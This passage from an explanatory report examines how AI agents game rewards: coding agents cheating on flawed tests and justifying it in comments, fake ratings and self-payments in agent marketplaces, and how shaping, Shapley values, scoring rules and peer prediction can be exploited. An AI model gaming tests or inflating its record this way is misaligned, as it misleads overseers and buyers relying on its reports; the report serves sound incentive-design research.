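In the experiments, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks across all problems, but on hard problems several chains of agents kept cheating after the agent that first cheated had left. In one set of chains, Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated more often at later steps and wrote increasingly persuasive code comments justifying the trick. When a cheating agent wrote plans instead of code, every model that followed the plans also produced some hacks.

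A record of passed tests can also bring a cheating agent more work. The researchers asked language models to assign problems to one of four coders, using each coder's past submissions and results. Several models chose the cheating coder more often than an honest version of the same model put in its place. A model could favour the cheating coder even if it didn't cheat on problems itself. If assignments earn reward, a cheating agent can be rewarded both for passing tests and for the extra work it receives.

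Asking coders to check whether they had really solved the problem reduced hacks for every model tested. Separate reviewing agents that could accept or reject each submission blocked most hacks. But most reviewers let more hacks through when they could see that the code had passed the flawed test, and the strictest rejected some honest solutions. These experiments covered only Python problems and three known tricks, so the rates may differ for other kinds of shared work.

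## How much activity is faked where AI agents pay and rate each other?

An AI agent that needs a web page scraped or a fact looked up can now buy the service from an unknown seller without a person approving the purchase. Two technical standards support these purchases, and both produce public counts that a seller can inflate.

The first, x402, builds payment into a web request. It takes its name from code 402, "Payment Required", which web designers reserved long ago and hardly anyone used. A purchase has four steps:

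1. The agent asks a server for something.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price and an address to pay.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to pay and repeats the request.
4. A company called a facilitator checks the signature and submits the payment to a blockchain, a public record of transactions kept by many computers. It usually pays the network fee too.

Most payments are tiny and use USDC, a cryptocurrency designed to stay worth one dollar. Firecrawl, for instance, charges one cent per query to scrape web pages, according to a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments*.

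The second standard, ERC-8004, provides public registries where anyone can list an agent or rate someone else's. A listing can link to a file that describes the agent's services. A rating is a number with optional labels, such as "trust" or "response time". Owners can't rate their own agents from their registered addresses, but they can from a new wallet. Reviewers don't have to show that they bought anything.

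Buyers who have never dealt with a seller have little else to go on. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, treat a good, long record as a form of capital because it attracts future work. Payment counts can also bring attention. The directory x402scan ranks services by completed payments, as Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*

### Registered agents that offer no service

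*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected every ERC-8004 registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain (BSC) | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
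| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

A registration without a service isn't necessarily fake. An owner may reserve an identity before the agent is ready, and some platforms register agents on behalf of users. One account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 new identities and passed nearly all of them on to separate addresses. But 53% of agents on Ethereum and 37% on Base had no link to a file. Owners who added a link later usually did so within a day, so most of the blank registrations will probably stay blank. The files on BSC are mostly valid but repetitive, and about 49,000 registrations use the same description of a trading agent.

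The number of registrations has kept growing, reaching 386,665 on 26 blockchains by 3 August, according to *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026). But counts from different sources don't always agree. Jin and colleagues found 11,705 ratings on BSC in August, fewer than half as many as Xiong and colleagues found there in May.

### How many reviewers are Sybil identities?

A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay network fees, so somebody has to send it some. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet back to its first funder and flagged reviewers as Sybil identities when their funding led back to the same source. They then removed those reviewers' ratings to see what was left.

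| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings that came from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no rating | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Rated agents that kept at least one | 84.2% | 22.1% | 13.2% |

A shared funder is, on its own, weak evidence that two wallets belong to the same person. If two strangers buy cryptocurrency on the same exchange and withdraw it to new wallets, both wallets may have the same first funder. Companies that manage wallets for many customers' agents create the same pattern. Xiong and colleagues exclude smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) as funders, but they don't describe excluding exchanges' wallets. Their percentages may therefore include some independent reviewers.

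The method can also miss Sybil identities. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets, and the exclusion would leave them out of the main count. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 did nothing else. A careful operator could also fund each wallet through a different exchange.

The reviewers' behaviour makes some of the flags much more convincing. On BSC, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, including 6,295 in their busiest 24 hours, and 73% of their scores were exactly 70. These reviewers wrote about three-quarters of all the ratings on BSC, so the result for that chain depends heavily on whether it was right to flag them.

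There are also reasons to doubt the ratings that don't depend on who funded whom. About 99% of ratings on Ethereum and Base, and all of them on BSC, included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Only 6.2% of Base reviewers had ever sent a USDC transfer of the type x402 uses. Some of the others may have tried a free service or paid from another wallet. But 41% of the rated agents on Base had no link to a registration file, so most of their reviewers are unlikely to have been ordinary customers.

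Suspected fake customers don't always raise an agent's score. Among Ethereum agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the average score by a median of 11 points. On BSC they lowered it by 9, and on Base they made almost no difference. Many of the labels on Base concern risk, so some flagged wallets there may belong to automated services that assess agents in bulk. Such a service would still be presenting one opinion as many, but it wouldn't necessarily be promoting anyone.

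### What it costs to move a rating

The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and it accepts scores far outside the usual range of 0 to 100. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one new rating can move the average to any target t if its value is

(n + 1)t − nm.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

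Limiting scores to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but someone could still submit several perfect scores. Raising the average of n ratings from m to t would take n(t − m)/(100 − t) perfect scores, rounded up. For example, an agent with four ratings averaging 80 would need four perfect scores to reach 90. Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent needed only one, because most agents have so few ratings. At the median network fee, that rating costs $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base.

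On Base, among agents to which the researchers could attribute payments, the median had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of the rating. This doesn't show that a better score would have brought in any of that money, because Xiong and colleagues didn't measure whether ratings affect sales. The standard also includes a warning against averaging everyone's ratings, and buyers are supposed to choose which reviewers to trust. A buyer who did this could ignore the attack, but the reviewer-reputation systems it would require don't exist yet.

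### Are payments harder to fake?

A payment to oneself costs only the fee, although making a payment seems more costly than writing a rating. Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, from September 2025 to June 2026.

The usual signs of wash trading are less useful in this market because honest agents are also automated, they often pay the same small amount thousands of times, and one company may fund many of their wallets. Ling and colleagues therefore checked whether the money ever reached someone outside the payer's group of linked wallets.

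| What happened to the money | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| It went to the same wallet or circulated within a closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| It went to a linked wallet in a group that wasn't completely closed | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| It went to a wallet outside any group the researchers identified | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Only the payments in the first row are proven to be fictitious. The second row may include companies that move money between their own wallets to keep track of real sales, although these transfers aren't separate purchases by independent customers. If every group with only one sign of a link were independent, the first two rows would together make up 72% of payments rather than 85%.

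Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025. All three stopped within two seconds of each other. In the second row, wallets linked to a service called lnpay made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which returned 98% of the money, all but $6,917, to the original funder.

Facilitators paid the network fees, just as a wholesaler paid the fee on Suyun Gu's options trades. Ling and colleagues estimate these fees at about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. When the largest facilitator began charging for each payment on 1 January 2026, daily payments fell by about 684,000. The drop is consistent with free payments having encouraged the activity, but some large groups of wallets were shutting down in the same weeks, and the study doesn't separate the two effects.

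Even the total volume of AI agent transactions is in dispute. ForkLog's *Bloomberg's AI Agent Transaction Volumes Overestimated by Fifteenfold* reports that estimates for the same 30 days in early 2026 ranged from about $3 million to $24 million, with fictitious payments still included.

### Ranking sellers by payments that cost the attacker money

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a ranking that ignores payments an attacker makes to itself. The paper comes from the research arm of Circle, which issues USDC and so has a commercial interest in making these payments more useful. The study uses 66 million x402 payments worth $6.1 million, made on 16 blockchains between March and August 2026. It dismisses ERC-8004 ratings partly because they are scarce, citing Xiong and colleagues for a total of under 4,000. Xiong and colleagues counted about 155,000, so the stronger objection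 is that few of the ratings appear to come from customers.

Anduin's designers compare it with three simpler rankings, all of which an attacker can inflate for little more than transaction fees:

- **Usage** counts payments to a seller. The attacker pays itself repeatedly.
- **Shared customers** counts the seller's customers who also use a business that the buyer already uses. The attacker creates many wallets, and each makes a tiny payment to such a business and another to the attacker.
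- **Shared customers' spending** adds up what those customers paid the seller. The attacker needs only one such wallet, which then makes a huge payment to the attacker's own business.

Anduin treats each past payment as a pipe whose capacity is the amount paid. Suppose a buyer has spent $4 at a weather service and now wants maps. Two of the weather service's other customers have also bought from a map seller. One spent $8 at each business, and the other spent $1 at each. The map seller's score is the amount that could flow to it from the buyer, through the weather service and then those two customers.

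In the simplest version, the buyer's own $4 is the narrowest pipe, so the map seller scores 4. Many popular sellers reach the same limit and tie. The version that performed best widens the buyer's pipe according to how many customers connect the weather service to the map seller. With two such customers, the pipe is $8 wide and the seller scores 8.

An attacker that runs a rival map service can pay itself any amount, but the flow must first pass through payments its fake customers made to the weather service. If they have spent $5 there, the attacker's score can't exceed 5, however many wallets it creates. To beat the honest seller, it has to spend more than $8 at a business it doesn't own.

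Ramji and colleagues tested the rankings on 813 buyers who later paid a seller for the first time. They checked where each ranking had placed that seller among an average of about 381 candidates. They also calculated the cost of pushing a fake seller to the top for all 813 buyers.

| Ranking | Actual choice ranked first | Actual choice ranked above a random alternative | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-25 place |
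|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage | 3.7% | 81% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Shared customers | 23.2% | 88% | $358 | $50 |
| Shared customers' spending | 12.1% | 75% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Anduin, best version | 22.8% | 87% | $8,259 | $554 |

Anduin predicts purchases about as well as counting shared customers does, and faking first place in its ranking costs 23 times as much. Both figures in the table use the same weighting of payments. The paper's headline accuracy of 23.6% uses a different weighting, for which the paper gives no attack cost.

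Ramji and colleagues define the usage ranking by the number of different buyers, and their data contain only 136,646 buyers. At a fee of 1.7 cents per buyer, first place would cost at most about $2,300. The much higher cost given for first place is misleading because it covers 12.8 million of these fees, enough to overtake the seller with the most payments.

The $8,259 for Anduin is a fifth of what the 813 buyers had spent in the previous 90 days. An attacker that captured more than a fifth of similar spending could therefore recover the cost. The purchases might also be useful to it, since the weather service provides data in return. The calculation assumes that the attacker doesn't own any business the buyer already uses. An attacker that runs one honest service could send its fake customers there and keep what they spend.

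Another weakness of the accuracy test is that Ramji and colleagues removed payments from a wallet to itself but not payments within linked groups, which made up most of the x402 payments that Ling and colleagues examined. Some of the 813 buyers may therefore belong to an operator's own network, in which case a ranking scores well by predicting where that operator sends its money next. Even a genuine purchase shows only that a buyer chose a seller, not that the buyer was satisfied. Counting the days on which a buyer paid a seller improved the prediction to 25.5%. Repeat purchases are better evidence of satisfaction and take time to fake, but the paper doesn't estimate how much faking them would cost.

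### Limiting the loss instead

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits how much money buyers can lose to dishonest sellers rather than trying to rank sellers correctly. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to others. A payment goes through only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the seller, and the payment ties up that trust until the buyer gives feedback or a deadline passes. Bad feedback uses up the trust permanently. If honest agents have extended a total of $20 of trust to an attacker's identities, they can't have more than $20 at risk with the attacker at once, even if the attacker creates thousands more identities.

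The bound held in tests with up to 10,000 artificial Sybil identities. But the system depends on a set of honest agents to supply the initial trust, and a seller can earn more trust through good service and then cheat. Authorising a typical payment on Ethereum costs about $0.04 to $0.21, several times the one-cent median payment in the Anduin data, so the method would suit larger purchases better.

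### Did an AI agent decide to fake anything?

None of these figures shows that an AI agent chose to fake activity. A blockchain records which wallet paid or rated another, but not whether a language model made the decision, its owner told it to, or a simple script acted without any AI. Three wallets that stopped within two seconds of each other were probably under common control, but a script could have run them. Owners can declare which agent addresses are theirs, but TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis firm, notes that most don't and that nobody verifies the declarations.

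The motive is also uncertain. Rankings and tokens linked to payment counts give operators a reason to inflate them, as the hope of an airdrop may have done on Polymarket, but some of the payments could be tests or internal bookkeeping. Ling and colleagues explicitly make no claim about intent. Researchers would need the agents' instructions and messages as well as the payments to tell these cases apart. *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026) does part of this by comparing wallet records with agents' communications in a running market. Without such records, the x402 and ERC-8004 data are better evidence of how cheaply someone can fake activity than of what AI agents do on their own.

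## How can a reward follow value that is hard to measure?

A soccer-playing robot rewarded for each touch of the ball learned to stand beside the ball and vibrate. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) recount this case in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, along with that of a bicycle-riding robot rewarded for moving towards a goal. The second robot rode in small circles and never reached the goal, because it gained reward when it moved closer and lost nothing when it moved away.

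### Charging for lost progress

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to reward progress without creating this loophole. Their method, potential-based shaping, uses a potential Φ(s), which is the designer's estimate of how promising a situation s is. When the agent moves from s to s', it receives a bonus of

γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

on top of its ordinary reward. The discount factor γ is at most 1 and sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay.

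Suppose γ = 1, and the potential is 1 when the robot is touching the ball and 0 when it isn't. Each touch earns 1 and each loss of contact costs 1, so a hundred rounds of vibration earn nothing. A flat reward of 1 per touch would have paid 100. The same cancellation occurs over any loop. If the agent goes from s₁ to s₂ to s₃ and back to s₁, its bonuses are

[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + [Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₃)] = 0.

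Over a whole attempt of N steps, the discounted bonuses add up to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The agent can't change its starting situation s₀, but it can influence where it finishes. A research agent whose potential rises by 0.1 for each document it gathers could stop after eight documents and keep 0.8. Forbes and colleagues credit Grześ (2017) with the solution of setting the potential to zero when the attempt ends. The last step then cancels whatever the agent had gained, so every attempt from the same start receives the same total bonus, −Φ(s₀).

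The theorem guarantees that adding the same amount to every attempt can't change which policy is best. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that this holds however poor the designer's estimates are. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, the shaped reward ranks all policies in the same order as the original. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added bonus may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

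*HarnessMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) applies this to a program that decides whether a language model should next retrieve information, check its work, revise it or submit it. The paper proves that a bonus for a particular act, such as checking, can change the best policy. Suppose submitting at once earns an average reward of 0.90, and a needless check lowers this to 0.85 by using up time. A bonus of 0.10 for checking makes the needless check the better choice. Limiting the bonus to once per attempt wouldn't help, because a single bonus is enough to change which choice is better. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the same general point about one-time bonuses, and adds that bonuses for every step can lead an agent to put off finishing. Yi and Song reward only the quality of the final result.

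### What shaping cannot do

The theorem doesn't cover how quickly the agent learns. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that shaping has the same effect on certain learners, including Q-learners like Byrd's trading agent, as giving them different starting estimates. A good potential therefore speeds up learning, while a bad one slows it down because the agent has to correct those estimates through experience.

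Another limitation is that a language model learns nothing extra from shaping if its training algorithm, like the one in the chemistry experiment, compares whole attempts at a question, because shaping adds the same amount to every attempt's total score. Shaping can help only if the algorithm credits steps separately.

If every attempt at a hard task fails, shaping also gives an attempt that nearly succeeded the same total as one that achieved nothing. *Tev* (2026) gives up the guarantee for this reason. It lets agents keep the reward for partial progress, but any attempt that passes the final test still outscores any that fails. An agent might then fake progress on tasks it can't complete, so the code that scores progress is separate from the final test. None of the gaming strategies that the designers tried earned any reward, though they may have missed some.

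Sources differ on whether a designer can revise the potential during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* reports that the guarantee still holds after such changes, whereas *Length Value Model* (2026) cautions that it no longer applies directly if the potential changes along with the policy. Much depends on whether the old or the new potential is subtracted when the agent leaves a situation. Suppose an agent receives 0.5 for reaching a situation, and the designer then raises that situation's potential to 0.8. If 0.5 is subtracted when the agent leaves, the two amounts still cancel. If 0.8 is subtracted, the agent has a net loss of 0.3 that its behavior did not cause, and lowering the potential would likewise give it an unearned gain.

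In a team, shaping doesn't remove existing incentives to do nothing. In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko extended the proofs to several agents and showed that shaping doesn't change the Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. If an equilibrium included an idle agent before shaping, it remains an equilibrium afterward.

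Shaping also depends on a sound final reward. If an agent can fool the judge of the final result, a shaped reward encourages this just as much as the original reward did.

### Paying for the difference an agent makes

When several agents produce one result, a difference reward pays each agent its marginal contribution:

Dᵢ = G(all agents) − G(all agents except i),

where G is the value of the joint result. In the six-person team described earlier, a member whose extra effort adds v would receive all of v instead of a sixth, so the effort would pay whenever it is worth more than it costs.

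Suppose three agents, A, B and C, review a program. A and B find the same bug, which is worth 6 to fix, and C finds another worth 4.

| Payment | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 10 |
| Difference reward | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

When agents A and B both find the same bug, each gets a difference reward of zero because the other would have found it anyway. This discourages duplication, but if each expects the other to do the work, neither finds the bug.

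The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides up the whole amount. It imagines the agents joining one at a time and pays each the value it adds on arrival, averaged over every possible order:

φᵢ = average of [G(earlier agents and i) − G(earlier agents)].

Three agents can arrive in six orders. A adds 6 in the three orders where it comes before B and nothing in the other three, so its average is 3. C adds 4 in every order.

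A's operator can exploit this method by opening a second account and reporting the bug again. Three accounts now report it, so each arrives first in a third of the orders and receives 2. The operator collects 4 instead of 3, and B's share falls to 2. With nine accounts, the operator would collect 5.40 of the 6 without finding anything new.

Difference rewards pay nothing for such copies, but an operator can exploit them by splitting interdependent work across accounts. Suppose one agent produces a data file and the only program that can read it, which are worth 10 together and nothing apart. They earn 10 if the operator submits both from one account. If the operator submits them from separate accounts, each account earns 10 because the other's part would be worthless without it, so the designer pays 20 for a result worth 10. The Shapley value would pay each account 5.

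### The cost of knowing what would have happened

For a team of ten agents, difference rewards require 11 values of G, one for the full team and one with each agent removed. An exact Shapley calculation can require 1,024, one for every possible subset of the team, although averaging over a random sample of the orders in which agents join reduces the work.

Each value may also take many runs to estimate because language models don't produce the same result every time. Suppose a team solves 60% of its problems with an agent and 55% without it. Measuring that 5-point difference with a standard error of 2.5 points takes about 780 attempts with the agent and 780 without.

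The designer also has to decide what "without" means. Deleting A's report from the record takes little computation, but it leaves everyone else's behaviour unchanged. If A had been absent, B might have searched the part of the program it had left to A. Rerunning the whole task would capture this, but would take far more computation.

*TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a comparison that takes less computation, for individual agents that answer questions about images, often using tools to crop or enlarge them. The system prompts the agent for a quick answer just before it uses a tool, and for another after it has seen the result and reasoned about it. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0. The reward for using the tool is the second score minus the first.

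| Answer before | Answer after | Reward for using the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 2 |
| Right | Right | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −2 |

The attempt also earns a separate reward for the final answer. When the agent was already right before the call, Feng and colleagues credit that reward to the earlier reasoning, not the call. When it is wrong both before and after, they don't penalize the call, so that the agent will keep trying tools on hard questions. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 68.1% across twelve tests, compared with 63.7% for the best of the other image agents they tested. The agents differed in more than their rewards, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of this reward alone.

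The comparison can still reward a decorative tool call. The second answer follows extra reasoning as well as the tool's result, so the agent may be rewarded for a useless crop when the reasoning improved the answer. If the agent makes several calls, they all share one score difference. The agent also writes the reasoning that precedes the first answer. Feng and colleagues note that it gains nothing by writing down the right answer early, because this raises both scores. But writing down a wrong answer early would lower only the first score and turn a reward of 0 into 2. A full shaping reward would prevent this by subtracting 2 for the reasoning that made the first answer wrong. The alteration test in Proof-of-Use avoids this particular trick because the system changes the evidence after the attempt is over.

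### Paying for a better forecast

Marginal contribution is much easier to calculate when each agent's work is a forecast. In a market scoring rule, proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, a sponsor publishes a starting probability for an event and anyone can replace it with a new one. Once the outcome is known, each participant receives the change in the forecast's score that it caused. With a logarithmic score, moving the forecast from p to p' pays

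b ln(p'/p) if the event occurs, and
b ln[(1 − p')/(1 − p)] if it doesn't,

where b sets the size of the payments.

| Change in forecast | Payment if the event occurs | Payment if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | b ln 1.4 = 0.34b | −0.51b |
| 0.7 to 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 to 0.5 | −0.34b | 0.51b |

Repeating a forecast earns nothing, and the first and last rows cancel whatever the outcome, just as shaping bonuses do over a loop. The score of the current forecast acts as the potential. An agent that raises the forecast to 0.7 gains 0.08b on average if the true chance is 70%. If the true chance is still 50%, it loses 0.09b on average, so an agent can expect to lose by moving the forecast without information.

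Using extra accounts doesn't increase the total payment either. If one account moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.6 and another moves it from 0.6 to 0.7, their payments add up to the same 0.34b. When the starting forecast is 0.5, the sponsor can lose at most b ln 2, or 0.69b, however many accounts take part. Chen and colleagues budget for this maximum loss on every contract in their simulation. The rule also lets participants trade against the sponsor at any time, so the sponsor doesn't have to reward anyone for posting quotes.

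But the sponsor has to be able to collect from those who lose. Otherwise, an operator with two free accounts could use one to push the forecast to 0.99 and the other to push it to 0.01, then collect on the winning account and abandon the losing one. Requiring each account to deposit its largest possible loss prevents this.

A participant may also gain by misleading others. Suppose an agent has evidence that an event's probability is 0.7 but first moves the forecast from 0.5 down to 0.3. If others treat this move as evidence and lower the forecast to 0.2, the agent can then raise it to 0.7. When the event occurs, the agent loses 0.51b on the first move and gains 1.25b on the second, for a total of 0.74b. This is more than twice what it would have earned by honestly moving the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7. As with spoofing, this works only if others react to the false signal and the agent can move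 again before someone corrects the forecast.

The method's main limitation is that somebody eventually has to establish the outcome. It is easy to check whether a company released a dataset by Friday, but harder to judge whether a report is well reasoned. A designer can sometimes have experts judge a random sample of reports and pay participants to forecast the experts' verdicts. Participants must also be unable to control the outcome. Chen and colleagues warn that some contracts give traders a reason to cause the event themselves, and recommend not listing such contracts. They also want to keep the people or programs that decide outcomes separate from those that trade.

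### Paying for agreement when there is no outcome

Often nobody finds out how good an AI agent's services were, even when buyers have rated them. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, rewards a reviewer according to how well its report predicts another reviewer's report on the same thing.

Suppose half of all services are good, and a careful reviewer judges a service correctly 80% of the time. Two careful reviewers who make independent mistakes agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. If one of them calls a service good, the other will do the same with a probability of 0.68. The designer can therefore pay

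1 + ln(probability of the partner's report, given one's own).

This comes to 0.61 when the reports match and −0.14 when they don't. A reviewer who sees a good service and has an honest partner expects 0.37 for reporting it as good and 0.10 for lying, so honesty is an equilibrium. Calling everything good without looking is also an equilibrium, and it earns more than honesty because the reports always match and each reviewer receives 0.61.

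Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) addressed this problem by having each reviewer judge several things. In a simple version of their method, a reviewer's average payment is

(rate of agreement on the same service) − (rate of agreement on different services).

The second term removes the reward for giving everything the same rating. On BNB Smart Chain, for example, one group of flagged reviewers gave exactly 70 in 73% of their ratings, so they would have agreed almost as often about different agents as about the same one.

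The table compares the two methods, before the cost of any effort.

| What the two reviewers do | Agree on the same service | Agree on different services | 2005 method pays | 2013 method pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both check carefully | 68% | 50% | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Both always say "good" | 100% | 100% | 0.61 | 0 |
| One checks, one always says "good" | 50% | 50% | 0.24 | 0 |
| Both follow the same irrelevant clue | 100% | 50% | 0.61 | 0.50 |

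The 2013 method makes careful work the better-paid equilibrium, provided the designer scales up the payments enough to make up for the effort. But doing nothing is still an equilibrium. The third row shows that a reviewer whose partner always says "good" earns nothing by checking, so neither reviewer has a reason to start checking alone.

The last row shows the greatest difficulty for language models. Suppose two copies of one model both favour services with long descriptions, half the descriptions are long, and length has nothing to do with quality. The copies always agree when they review the same service but only half the time when they review different ones, so the 2013 method gives them a reward of 0.50, nearly three times the reward for careful work. The method treats any agreement about a particular service as evidence of knowledge, which is reasonable only if the reviewers make their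 mistakes independently. Different models may share mistakes too, because developers train them on similar data.

Chen and colleagues argue that agreement among copies should count as a single source. To apply this, the designer has to know which reports come from copies, but operators may not disclose which model they use. An operator with two accounts can also arrange for them to agree, for instance by approving every service whose name starts with A through M. Pairing reviewers at random across operators and models makes both problems less likely. Replacing the partner's report with an expert's in a few randomly chosen cases also helps, but the designer then has to pay for some of the direct measurement that peer prediction was supposed to avoid.

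### What each method needs and prevents

| Method | What the designer has to observe | Padding | Decoration | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | The final result, and an estimate of progress at each step | Adds no bonus overall | Adds no bonus overall | Faked progress adds nothing overall, but a faked final result still pays |
| Marginal contribution | The result with and without each agent's act | Earns nothing if the designer tests each act separately | Earns nothing if the comparison isolates the act | Copies can raise a Shapley share, and splitting connected work can raise difference rewards |
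| Market scoring rule | Every change to the forecast, and the eventual outcome | Repeated forecasts earn nothing | Research that doesn't change the forecast earns nothing | Extra accounts gain nothing if participants post deposits and can't control the outcome |
| Peer prediction (2013 method) | Independent reports on the same items, and reports on other items | Constant or random reports earn nothing on average | Checking and then ignoring the results earns nothing on average | Coordinated accounts can earn more than honest reviewers |

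Where anyone can open an account, methods vulnerable to fabrication need a separate safeguard, such as deposits or flow-based ratings, which limit how much fake customers can add to a seller's score. Gated rewards require only the final result and a record of the agent's actions, but they still reward searches done only for show when the attempt succeeds.

An action that earns an agent no reward may still cost the designer money, as a query to a paid database does, and none of the four methods deducts this cost by itself. The designer can subtract the cost from the final reward before applying shaping, or from the value of the joint result before calculating each agent's contribution. The deduction has to be close to the true cost, because too large a deduction would also discourage queries that are worth making.

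## Which lessons from exchanges hold for AI agents, and which do not?

If an exchange pays more for a trade than the trade costs, people will trade with themselves, and the same is true of marketplaces where AI agents can hire each other. Suppose a marketplace takes a 5% commission on each job and, to attract business, gives sellers tokens worth 8% of the price. An operator with two agents can have one pay the other $100 for no work. The operator pays a $5 commission and receives $8 in tokens, for a profit of $3. If the marketplace cut the tokens to 4%, the operator would lose $1 on each fake job, provided it pays the commission itself.

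In training, a round trip is any series of actions that returns an agent to where it started, like the bicycle robot's circles. Potential-based shaping serves the same purpose as the taker fee, because an agent that gains reward by moving toward a state loses it again by moving away. A taker fee larger than the rebate is stricter, since every round trip then loses money, whereas shaping only gives each loop a net reward of zero.

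A fee also affects a trader and an AI agent differently. A trader who pays it has less money, but when an agent uses a search engine that charges fees, its operator pays them, and the agent will try to spend less only if its training or instructions take the cost into account.

### Unfilled quotes and unused results

A stub quote and an ignored search result both leave a record that looks like useful work, but it is easier for others to tell whether a quote was useful. A bid of $9.99 for a $10 share protects everyone who might need to sell, even if nobody does, and the order book shows this. A search that doesn't change an agent's answer may also be useful, for instance by confirming a doubtful fact, but the record of the search doesn't show whether it was.

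A designer can test whether a result affected the answer by replacing it and seeing whether the answer changes. The program can be restarted from the same point hundreds of times with only that one change. An exchange can calculate what a customer would have paid without one market maker's quotes, but it can't rerun the trading session to see how the other market makers would have reacted.

Rewarding use is safer than rewarding posting if the user is independent. A filled order normally requires a stranger who wants to trade. But the only user of an agent's search results is often the agent itself, so when it reports that a result was helpful, it is in effect on both sides of the trade. Proof-of-Use therefore tests the agent's report by altering the evidence. A second agent's report is more reliable, but only if that agent has a different operator and doesn't share the first agent's reward.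 Rewarding use also gives nothing to an agent that carefully checks a contract and finds no mistakes, just as an exchange's rebate gives nothing to a trader whose posted orders go unfilled.

### Judging a contribution later

Exchanges keep observing prices after each trade, which helps them judge whether a quote was good. Suppose a maker sells 100 contracts at 52 cents. If the midpoint is 51 cents a minute later, the maker has earned about a cent per contract for providing the quote. If the midpoint is 56 cents, the buyer probably knew something the maker didn't, and the maker has lost 4 cents per contract.

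Many tasks given to agents never produce anything like this later price. A company that asks an agent to compare suppliers may never learn how the rejected ones would have performed. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, paying per report led to more wrong settlements. Even the final verdict there depended on a reviewer, and the repeated reports used up that reviewer's time. Other tasks have better checks than a market does. A proof checker can show at once whether a proof is valid, while a price can move for reasons unrelated to the quote.

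Later prices are also unreliable when few people trade. When hardly anyone but Gu was trading an option, the next recorded price might have come from another of his own trades.

### Fines, bans and copies

The SEC knew who the PHLX traders were, so it could take back their profits, fine them and bar two of them from the industry. An operator can close an AI agent's account and run the same program under a new name, so the agent's deposit may be the most there is to lose.

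The problem is identifying who is behind an account, and it isn't unique to AI agents. People could open thousands of wallets on Polymarket when it didn't verify users, whereas regulators can fine a company that runs its agents under its own name.

Copying also spreads bad behavior and makes it easier to correct. If a hundred firms use the same model and it has learned to post useless quotes, all hundred will post them. A single update to the model could stop them all, which a fine on one trader could not do.

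Rare but heavy penalties work less well in training than on people. A fine can deter a trader who has never paid one, but a penalty in training normally affects a model only when one of its attempts incurs it. In the earlier example of an act that earned a reward of 1, a penalty of 74 was enough to make honest work more rewarding than faking if the designer caught slightly more than 1% of fakes. But if a training run contains 100 faked attempts and the detector has a 1% chance of catching each, there is a 37% chance that it catches none, in which case training would reinforce faking as if there were no penalty.

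### How training spreads habits that nobody chose

Gu understood how brokers handled fees and built a scheme around it. Training can produce a similar exploit without anyone planning it, much as natural selection spreads a trait, with reward taking the place of reproductive success. Biologists describe selection with the Price equation. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level from one generation to the next equals the covariance between the trait and relative reproductive success.

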